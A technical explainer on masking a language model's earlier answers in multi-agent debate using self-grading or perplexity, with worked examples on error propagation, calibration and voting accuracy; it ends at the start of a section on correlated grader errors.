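# Filtering a language model's earlier answers by self-grading and perplexity before they are reused

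## How earlier answers are reused, and where the filter sits

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text in its prompt. The software draws one, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats. The prompt therefore includes both the user's question and everything the model has written so far. If the second line of a solution mistakenly gives half of 48 as 26, the third line starts from 26.

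The model's own output therefore works as evidence about what should come next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that this happens because much of training consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and after a run of mistakes the most likely continuation may be another mistake. The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models with thinking mode on.

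Filtering removes some of a model's earlier answers before the model reads them again. There are two ways to do this with little compute. One asks the model to grade each earlier answer YES, NO or NOT SURE. The other computes each answer's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, and keeps only the answer with the lowest value. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested both in the same procedure in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*. They call an earlier answer a "memory", the grading filter "subjective masking" and the perplexity filter "objective masking".

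### Three places where a model rereads its own text

Tian and colleagues modify the version of multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model ("agents") answer a question independently. The software then pastes the answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, and it can repeat this for as many rounds as the budget allows. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds.

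On reasoning tasks, they compared debate with methods including majority vote, also known as self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and returns the most common one. If five samples give 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, majority vote returns 12. On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, the ChatGPT model of the time scored 67.0% alone, 69.0% with majority vote and 81.8% with debate. Three agents debating over two rounds write six answers, so Tian and colleagues also give majority vote six answers. With the number of answers equal, debate beats majority vote with some models and loses to it with others.

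Reuse also happens inside a single chain of reasoning, where each step becomes part of the input for the next. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* that a model may detect a bad step and back out of it, or it may build on the false premise. Their filter evaluates one new step at a time and either accepts it or discards it and has the model write another from the same starting point.

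*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes agents that store records of their actions and results, sometimes with rules drawn from them, and later copy the relevant entries into the prompt for a new task. A mistake can therefore reappear long after the task that produced it.

Debate is the easiest of these settings to filter, because it already provides several answers to the same question to compare. A step filter has to generate the alternatives itself. Stored notes are usually about different tasks, so it is less clear what to compare them with.

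### The loop on one question

As an invented example, a model might be asked how much money a café takes in a day if it sells 48 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $3 each. The right answer is $216.

In the first round, three agents answer without seeing each other's work. Agent 1 adds 48 and 24 to get 72 muffins, multiplies by 3 and answers $216. Agent 2 multiplies only the afternoon's 24 muffins by 3 and answers $72. Agent 3 doubles where it should halve, counts 144 muffins and answers $432, so a vote at this point would be a three-way tie.

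The next step is to score the answers. The table shows one possible outcome, with invented grades and perplexities. Answers marked 1 stay in the next prompt, and answers marked 0 are removed.

| Earlier answer | Grade | Mask, lenient rule | Mask, strict rule | Perplexity | Mask, lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: $216 | YES | 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Agent 2: $72 | NO | 0 | 0 | 1.31 | 1 |
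| Agent 3: $432 | NOT SURE | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

The lenient rule treats NOT SURE as YES, and the strict rule treats it as NO. The perplexity filter goes wrong in this example because Agent 2's short, tidy solution has the lowest perplexity of the three. How often this happens in practice would have to be measured.

Tian and colleagues write the masking step as

$$\widehat{\mathcal{M}}_r^{(i)} = M^{(i)} \odot \mathcal{M}_r, \qquad M^{(i)} = g_i(\mathcal{M}_r).$$

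Here $\mathcal{M}_r$ is the list of all answers from round $r$. The function $g_i$ is agent $i$'s scoring, which turns that list into a mask $M^{(i)}$ of ones and zeros. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which keeps the answers marked 1 and removes those marked 0. Agent $i$ reads the resulting list, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}_r^{(i)}$, in round $r+1$. Under the strict rule, the mask is (1, 0, 0) and the list holds only the $216 solution. Ordinary debate is the special case in which every mask is (1, 1, 1). Since all the agents are copies of one model, Tian and colleagues compute the mask once and share it.

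In the second round, each agent receives the surviving answers and their reasoning as potential solutions, along with the question again and an instruction to solve it step by step. If only the $216 solution survives, the agents might answer $216, $216 and $432, and the vote returns $216. If the $72 solution is the only one left, they may redo the sum and correct the mistake, or all three may copy it.

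With the default two rounds, the filter runs once, and the second round's answers go to the vote unfiltered. More rounds would repeat the scoring and answering, with a single vote at the end.

When every earlier answer is wrong, lowest-perplexity selection still keeps one, but self-grading can reject them all. Tian and colleagues state no rule for that case. Taken literally, the equation leaves an empty list, and the agents would start again from the question alone.

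### What can be wrong with an earlier answer

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. In another example, a model summarizes an article about a company that missed analysts' revenue forecasts and writes that the company beat them. That statement counts as false because it contradicts the article, regardless of any facts outside it.

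Definitions of "hallucination" differ on borderline cases. Liu and colleagues exclude claims that nobody can check against the chosen reference. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the word only for errors stated without qualification, so a wrong guess presented as a guess would not count.

Fallacious content is reasoning with an invalid step, whether or not the final answer is right. Agent 2's arithmetic is correct, since half of 48 is 24 and 24 times 3 is 72, but it mistakes the afternoon's sales for the whole day's. An agent could also reach the right answer through two errors that cancel. For example, it could calculate half of 48 as 26, add that to 48 to get 74, and then multiply 74 by 3 and get 216 instead of 222.

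On hard problems, models often reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a human check of 117 correct final answers to competition mathematics problems, which found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of them and behind none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes a solution whose equation yields −827 but whose next line gives 73, the correct answer.

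"Right" has two meanings for a filter. Experiments on debate usually score the final answer, while Tian and colleagues use a prompt to grade whether the whole solution is correct. A grade of NO may therefore be correct even when the solution's final answer is right.

### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

Both filters rest on a score, and a score can be good in two quite separate ways.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

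Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show how it differs from calibration with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a score of 0.99 for every right answer and 0.97 for every wrong one ranks the answers perfectly but is badly overconfident if half of them are wrong. Some papers, including *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), use "calibration" to mean the ranking ability, so readers need to check which property a paper means.

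The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.500 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before solving mathematics problems and 0.791 afterwards. The filters work on finished answers, so they correspond to the second measurement, where discrimination was better.

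Even a high AUROC can mislead, because most evaluations pool answers to many different questions. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, illustrate the problem with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and with a score that is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. Put numbers on it:

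| | Answers | Right | Score on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 |
| Hard questions | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |

The score is perfectly calibrated, and its pooled AUROC is 0.95 because most right answers come from easy questions and most wrong ones from hard questions. The score only separates easy questions from hard ones, so it can't help a filter in a debate, which has to choose among three answers to the same question. Those three answers always have the same score, which makes the AUROC within a question 0.5.

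Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore propose a within-question measure, which is how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. They tested the measure on a weighted majority vote, in which confident answers count for more, using nine models and four sets of questions.

The best-calibrated score was a plain 0-or-1 self-rating, with a calibration error of 0.005 after a standard rescaling. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it ranked the right one higher in 52.2% of pairs. A weighted vote over ten answers using this score needed 10% fewer samples than a plain vote with the same accuracy. Using the probability the model gives to the rating "1" raised the calibration error to 0.030, but it ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly and reduced the samples needed by 46%. Calibration error was therefore a poor guide for choosing among answers to one question,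 and the share of pairs ranked correctly is the more useful measure.

### Filtering, correcting, voting and abstaining

Several other techniques use the same kinds of score, and it is easy to run them together with filtering.

A filter removes some earlier answers from the prompt and leaves the rest unchanged, so it cannot supply a correct answer when none of them is correct. Correction, by contrast, has the model criticize an answer and write a better one. In the debate loop, any correction happens after filtering, when the agents answer again.

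The filter runs before the majority vote, which is the last step. The vote uses only final answers, but the filter evaluates whole solutions, so it can keep a single sound solution that two wrong ones would outvote. If the filter discards that solution instead, the vote is taken over later answers that the model wrote without it.

A system that abstains gives the user no answer when its confidence is low, so it also withholds some right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Filtering out a right earlier answer may do less damage, because the agents can work it out again.

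The two tasks also need different things from a score. To abstain well, a system must know which questions it is likely to get wrong, and the easy-and-hard score above would work very well for that. Used as a filter with a cutoff of 0.5, the same score would keep every answer to an easy question and drop every answer to a hard one, including the few that were right.

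## How wrong earlier answers mislead later reasoning

A wrong answer can spread between agents in a debate, even though debate is meant to let them correct one another. Tian and colleagues give an example from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. In the first round, Agent 1 solves the problem correctly and Agent 2 gets it wrong. In the second round, after reading both solutions, Agent 1 switches to a wrong answer. This is one hand-picked case, so we can't infer from it how often agents abandon right answers.

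### Starting a debate from known answers

In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) controlled the answer each agent started with. They had the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, five times each. They kept the questions it answered correctly at least twice and incorrectly at least twice. Three of the stored answers to each question, with their reasons, became the starting positions of three agents, which debated 1,000 such questions.

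The debates came in three versions. In the simplest, agents delivered whole messages in a fixed order, starting with one whose answer was wrong. In the second, agents bid for the next turn based on how urgent it was for them to speak. The third also let an agent interrupt after any sentence, and the software discarded the rest of the interrupted message.

| Starting answers | Fixed order | Bidding for turns | Bidding and interruptions |
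|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| One right, two wrong | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |

When two of the three agents started with the right answer, a majority vote before the debate would have been correct every time, but fixed-order debate lost the right answer on almost a third of those questions. The accuracy of the two agents that started out right fell from 100% to about 60% within the first 200 tokens and then partly recovered.

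Some of this switching may not come from persuasion, because the model's answers to these questions vary between attempts. An agent that ignored the discussion and solved the question again would often change its answer. Comparing the two rows controls for this. Replacing one right starting answer with a wrong one lowered final accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points in every version. The effect would probably be smaller on questions the model answers consistently.

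Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied how agents behave when most of the group agrees. They used logic puzzles in which each player is a knight, who tells the truth, a knave, who lies, or a spy, who may do either. Each agent first assigns every player a role on its own. The agents then discuss the players one at a time and can revise each role after the discussion.

Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the correct role more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves far less often, in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and as few as 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

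These agents held the wrong view themselves, so they may have failed partly because they couldn't solve the puzzle. But Flash-Lite's correction rate differed significantly between teams, which suggests that the other agents' answers mattered too.

### Why agreement strengthens a mistake

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a mathematical account of this pull. They assume that a model reads a prompt by inferring a "latent concept", the idea behind the text. For a word problem, the concept might be a particular reading of the question. If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the earlier answers and $z'$ is the new answer, then

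$$P(z' \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \sum_{\theta} P(z' \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

The sum runs over all concepts $\theta$, and every probability is the model's own. Without the product at the end, the expression describes what the model would write from the question alone. The product gives more weight to concepts that make the earlier answers likely.

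The café problem illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Suppose the model, working alone, gives the correct whole-day reading odds of 4 to 1 over the afternoon-only reading, a probability of 80%. Suppose also that each earlier answer is three times as likely under the reading it follows as under the other.

With one whole-day answer and two afternoon-only answers in the prompt, the odds of the correct reading become 4 × 3 to 1 × 3 × 3, or 12 to 9, and its probability drops to 57%. Removing both wrong answers raises it to 92%, while removing only the right answer lowers it to 31%.

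The product counts every repetition as new evidence, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy's agreement is much weaker evidence than the formula implies. Estornell and Liu use the term "shared misconception" for cases where several agents favor the same wrong concept, and they derive that expected accuracy falls as more agents share it. Adding identical agents doesn't solve the problem, because the chance that another round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as their number grows. In Tian and colleagues' simpler model, an agent's chance of answering correctly falls exponentially with the number of wrong answers it reads.

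The derivation assumes that once a model has settled on a concept, the question and the earlier answers no longer affect what it writes. This assumption fails when a model redoes a calculation and finds an error in an earlier answer. The theory therefore covers a model's tendency to agree with earlier answers but not its ability to check them, and checking is the main reason to hold a debate.

Estornell and Liu also directly tested how repetition among earlier answers affects a model. They showed models 11 earlier answers and varied how many gave the same randomly chosen response. The more often that response appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Keeping only five answers, chosen to differ from one another, weakened the effect. The models were GPT-3.5, two Llama models and Mistral 7B, all now old.

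### When the mistakes are the model's own

A mistake can also grow within a single answer. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes/no questions, such as whether 9,677 is prime. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and justified the answer afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

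ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims in its own explanations when given them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain most of these claims. The models had answered before reasoning, and then wrote text that agreed with the answer.

Asking the models to reason first removed most of the errors, and today's reasoning models do this by default. But models still often build on false statements. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-27B, on factual questions. In 111 of 600 responses, the model committed to a single wrong fact and then added at least one claim that depended on it. That count alone doesn't show that the model would have got the later claim right without the earlier error.

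Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of earlier errors using a task in which the model keeps a running total. The prompt gives a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn the model adds the number for one more word. The researchers replaced the model's earlier totals with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns count as errors.

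Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, used without extended reasoning, were less accurate when the history contained mistakes. With an error-free history they were almost perfect at turn 100, so prompt length can't be the whole explanation.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested a setup closer to debate. They inserted a wrong answer into a conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked the question again. For mathematics and code, the inserted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake. Performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on code across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%, roughly what one would expect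 from the account of repeated answers in debate.

### Recognizing a mistake and resisting it

There would be little need to remove bad text if models could spot it and then ignore it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested these two abilities separately. They mainly used five DeepSeek R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which write a long "thinking" passage before they answer.

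The researchers prepared four types of unhelpful text:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- reasoning about the right question that reaches a wrong answer

In the recognition test, the model read a question and one of these texts and judged whether the text was useful. In the recovery test, the researchers placed the same text at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue.

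The larger models recognized unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, but they did badly when their own thinking began with it. Accuracy dropped for all four types of text, by as much as 92% of its original value. When the unrelated reasoning was short, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, even though larger models were better at recognizing it.

Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short unrelated passage. In 28, the model continued the passage's line of thought. In 29, it paused at least once to check its work, but only checked details within the line of reasoning it was already following.

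Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the text contained wrong reasoning or full-length reasoning about an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

The gap between recognizing bad text and recovering from it was clearest for text unrelated to the question, which rarely appears in a debate. Wrong reasoning about the right question is more relevant, and the models also struggled to recognize it. They were worse at judging such reasoning than at solving the question from scratch. The recovery test is also harsher than a debate, because the model continues the bad text as its own thinking.

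Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put complete wrong solutions in the prompt, as in a debate, and told 11 reasoning models to check them before solving the problem. They then repeated the test with one wrong solution, telling the models that it was wrong and warning them not to copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks.

Correctly judging an earlier solution to be wrong didn't reliably help a model. Cheng and colleagues kept only the responses in which a model had explicitly judged the solution incorrect. In those responses, the Nemotron models partly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did with no earlier solution.

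One reason wrong earlier answers mislead models is that models reuse an approach even when they reject its result. Cheng and colleagues showed this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution forms a tree of operations, so counting the edits that turn one solution into another measures how similar they are. Solutions written after reading a wrong attempt were more similar to that attempt than solutions written without it, and labeling the attempt as wrong did not remove the resemblance.

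A wrong stated answer can be enough to mislead a small model. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a test of one such model on 150 commonsense questions, with worked reasoning in the prompt. Corrupting the final step, which contained the answer, cut accuracy from 82% to 29%, while corrupting the step before it had no measurable effect. Without the supplied reasoning, the model answered only 9% of the questions correctly, so it had little basis for correcting a wrong answer.

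Agents that carry out long tasks can also notice an error without recovering from it. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators labeled every step of 2,620 runs by current models. Agents operating a computer noticed their errors but stayed stuck. Software engineering agents often missed their errors but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed the errors. A debate about a mathematics problem usually has no such feedback.

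This evidence favors removing bad text over flagging it. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns reduced the harm from past errors, while prompting models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues had the model write a strategy before seeing an earlier solution, then use that strategy to keep only the steps it considered correct and useful. On difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 58% with no earlier solution, 36% to 38% with a wrong one (depending on the prompt), and 55% with the filtered version.

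On a code-reasoning test, the filter was less successful. Qwen3-32B scored 76% with no earlier solution, about 54% with a wrong one and 63% after filtering. The model had to decide which steps to keep, and its judgment was unreliable. This filter edits solutions, whereas masking keeps or drops each one whole, so masking may not recover exactly as much accuracy.

### Whether newer models are less affected

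The strongest models in Cheng and colleagues' tests lost much less than the others. The table averages their results on four sets of 10 to 21 high-school competition problems that open models solved only some of the time.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 57.4% |
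| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so later models may lose even less. But this test may have been easy for them, because the wrong solutions came from weaker open models, and a stronger model may detect errors that it would never make itself. In a debate among copies of one model, the wrong answers come from the model itself, so it is more likely to find them plausible.

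This explanation fits the heavy losses that Nam and colleagues measured, since the researchers mostly used each model's own common mistakes. The models they tested also had less chance to reason, because GPT-4.1 has no extended thinking and the researchers capped Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 2,048 tokens.

Thinking doesn't protect a model in every setting. Qwen3's thinking mode removed the effect of past errors in the running-total task, yet Qwen3-32B lost 16 points after reading one wrong solution to a competition problem. In the running-total task, the history contained only totals, and the thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to them. Cheng and colleagues supplied full solutions and told the model to examine them. Debate does the same, so their result is probably the better guide to how errors affect debate.

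### What a wrong answer can contribute

Despite these losses, debate often improves accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, agents' average accuracy rose from 35% to 77% with four players and from 23% to 45% with eight. Estornell and Liu tested four models on four sets of questions, and six debating copies of a model scored higher than a single answer from it in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the gains were small, and a majority vote over several answers might have produced part of them. When two of the three agents in Kimura and colleagues' debates began with wrong answers, the group still finished with the right one on 37% to 50% of questions.

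Those results show that agents can benefit from reading a mixture of right and wrong answers, but not that the wrong ones helped. Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that wrong answers can help. On one set of 16 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 21.9% with no earlier solution and 27.0% with two wrong ones. The Nemotron models sometimes did better after correctly rejecting a wrong solution than with no earlier solution, although counting only the responses that rejected it favors runs that were already going well.

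Repairing a wrong solution can also work better than starting again. GPT-OSS-120B scored 68.8% on another competition set when it first revised a wrong solution and then worked from the revision, compared with 61.0% from a clean prompt. On the science questions, the same procedure lowered its score from 58.2% to 46.9%. The extra computation used in the revision step may also explain part of the gain.

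*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports that a model learned more from reinforcement learning when its prompts included wrong solutions to other problems than when they included none. When the prompts included correct solutions to the same problem, the model learned to copy the answer. This result concerns what a model learns over many problems, so it is weak evidence about whether to keep a wrong answer in a particular debate.

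A filter that removes too much can lower accuracy by discarding correct earlier solutions, which generally help. Cheng and colleagues saw this problem when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a solution wrong. Its accuracy after reading a wrong solution rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of competition problems, but it became notably worse at using correct solutions.

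## What a filter must achieve to help

Tian and colleagues argue for filtering with a probability model as well as experiments. In the model, an agent working alone answers correctly with probability $p$. After reading a set of earlier answers, $N$ of them wrong, it answers correctly with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = e^{-\alpha N}.$$

The larger the constant $\alpha$, the more easily wrong answers mislead the agent. Tian and colleagues conclude that removing wrong answers always helps, while adding agents helps only in some cases.

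### Debate against voting

This example uses three agents, a first-round accuracy of 60% and $\alpha = 0.5$. If each agent is right with probability $q$, at least two of the three are right with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$, which gives the last column of the table.

| Wrong answers in round one | How often | Each agent right in round two | Final vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 100% | 100% |
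| 1 | 43.2% | 60.7% | 65.7% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 36.8% | 30.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

Averaged over the four cases, two-round debate is right 59.6% of the time. A vote on the three first-round answers is right 64.8% of the time, so the second round lowers accuracy by about five points. A vote over six independent answers, the same number as in the debate, is right 68.3% of the time with ties broken by a coin toss. Debate beats the vote of three only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.43, which means that an agent that has read one wrong answer is still right 65% of the time.

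The value 0.5 is plausible. It predicts 66% accuracy after one wrong starting answer and 31% after two, compared with 69% and 37% in Kimura and colleagues' fixed-order debates.

Tian and colleagues compare debate and voting using upper and lower bounds instead of exact sums. With so few agents, the bounds are not very informative. For example, the lower bound for the vote of three is 5.8%.

### What the exponential formula leaves out

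The formula gives certain success whenever no wrong answer remains. Tian and colleagues describe this as an ideal case, and it is a generous assumption even when the agent has three right answers to read. It makes no sense when the filter has removed every answer, because the agents would then be starting again and their vote would be right 65% of the time, not the 100% that the formula gives.

The formula also has no penalty for deleting right answers. It gives 60.7% when the prompt contains two right answers and one wrong one, and still gives 60.7% after both right answers are deleted. No deletion can lower the result, so the claim that removing errors always helps follows largely from how the formula is constructed.

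Other theories of debate do give right answers a value. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) restates a theorem in which accuracy in the next round is strictly higher if at least one earlier answer fits the correct concept strongly. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) propose a model in which the loss from deleting an answer is easy to calculate. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Each time the agent reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

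Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. What it reads next changes the weights as follows:

| Answers left in the prompt | New weights | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong | 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| Two right | 5 and 2 | 71.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 4 and 3 | 57.1% |
| None | 3 and 2 | 60.0% |

Choi and colleagues prove that without a filter, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round of debate to the next. A round can raise or lower the belief, but the changes average zero. Their experiments roughly fit this. Over seven benchmarks, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with a plain vote and at most 73.8% with debate.

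In the counting model, a filter raises the expected belief in the right answer if the answers it keeps are right more often than the agent already is. A filter that keeps answers at random leaves it unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* for agents that state their confidence. Beliefs drift towards the right answer if confident answers get more weight and are more likely to be correct. A mask is an extreme version of this weighting, in which each answer gets a weight of one or zero.

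Agents in the counting model tally answers without reading the reasoning, so the model can't represent an agent that spots a mistake.

### The same grader on easy and hard questions

The share of kept answers that are right depends on the grader's error rates and on how many answers were right before filtering. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right, it keeps 54 right and 20 wrong, so 73% of the kept answers are right. If only 20 are right, it keeps 18 right and 40 wrong, so 31% of the kept answers are right.

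The grader multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, whatever the starting odds. When 20% of answers are right, the odds are 1 to 4, so the multiplier must exceed 4 for most accepted answers to be right. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers would therefore have to accept fewer than 22.5% of wrong ones.

The invented rates are close to some measured ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that eight language-model judges accepted, on average, 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

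Iyengar also derives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers and submits that one. Let $a$ be the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all. With $N$ answers, the system succeeds with probability

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the bracketed term is the chance that the grader accepts at least one. For the grader above, with three answers and 60% of them right, the success rate is 0.730 × 0.982, or 71.7%. More answers raise only the bracketed term, so the success rate never exceeds 73%.

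With a single answer, the formula gives 54%, below the 60% without a grader, because there is nothing to submit if the grader rejects the answer. Iyengar found this effect in a software-engineering agent, which solved 32.5% of tasks with one unfiltered attempt and 25.1% when that attempt was filtered. In a debate, the agents would get another try after a rejection.

These calculations all use the same pair of acceptance rates for every question, but graders behave differently on easy and hard questions. Iyengar tried to predict the gain from using nine judge calls instead of one on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with 64 candidate answers per question. The gain predicted from average rates was 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Using each question's own rates removed nearly all of the error.

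### What to do with NOT SURE

Suppose again that 60% of answers are right, and that the model grades them like this:

| | YES | NOT SURE | NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 35% | 30% | 35% |

Out of 100 answers, 12 right and 12 wrong ones get NOT SURE. An answer with that grade is therefore right half the time, somewhat less often than the average answer. The lenient rule keeps these answers and the strict rule drops them, with the following effects on a set of three:

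| | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers kept | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| Right among those kept | 60% | 67.5% | 75% |
| No wrong answer left | 21.6% | 40.5% | 63.6% |
| No right answer left | 6.4% | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| Nothing left | 0% | 0.8% | 8.5% |

The strict rule nearly triples the chance that a prompt contains no wrong answers, but it also triples the chance that a prompt contains no right ones. The exponential formula includes only the first effect. To show how much this matters, the figures give the accuracy of the final vote for both rules under both models, with starting weights of 3 and 2 in the counting model.

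| Filter | Exponential model | Counting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 64% |
| Lenient | 73% | 68% |
| Strict | 86% | 69% |
| Perfect | 100% | 78% |
| Deletes everything | 100% | 65% |

The strict rule gains 26 points in the exponential model and 5 in the counting model, where it reaches 69%. A plain vote of six answers achieves about the same accuracy without any grading. Larger starting weights would make the agents harder to sway and the gain even smaller.

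The best rule also depends on how hard the questions are. If 90% of answers are right, an answer graded NOT SURE is still right 86% of the time, and throwing it out is wasteful. If 20% are right, such an answer is right only 14% of the time, but the strict rule discards every answer in about one debate in five. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found that the strict rule helped some models and hurt others.

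### The cost of keeping only one answer

Lowest-perplexity selection always leaves an answer in the prompt, but it discards any information about whether the answers agreed. If two answers are right and one is wrong, a majority vote always picks the right answer, while a selector no better than chance passes on the wrong one a third of the time. When that happens, the agents can't see that the other two answers differed from it.

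When only one of three answers is right and the two wrong ones match, a majority vote fails, but random selection still picks the right answer a third of the time. At 60% accuracy, this case is less common than two right answers and one wrong (28.8% of questions against 43.2%), where random selection does worse than the vote. Overall, random selection is right 60% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the vote. At 20% accuracy, random selection does better, with 20% against 10.4%.

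Suppose the selector is $r$ times as likely to pick each right answer as each wrong one. Given one right and one wrong answer, it picks the right one with probability $r/(r+1)$. To match a vote of three answers that are each right 60% of the time, $r$ must be about 1.36, so the selector has to choose correctly in about 58% of such pairs.

This requirement is modest. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, the best of the self-ratings described earlier ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly. Under the same assumption, a score that accurate would select a right answer 68% of the time, which only matches a vote of six. Perplexity may not rank answers to the same question that well, so its accuracy has to be measured.

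### When answerer and grader make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the answers are independent of one another and that the grades are too. Neither assumption holds when the same model writes and grades all the answers.

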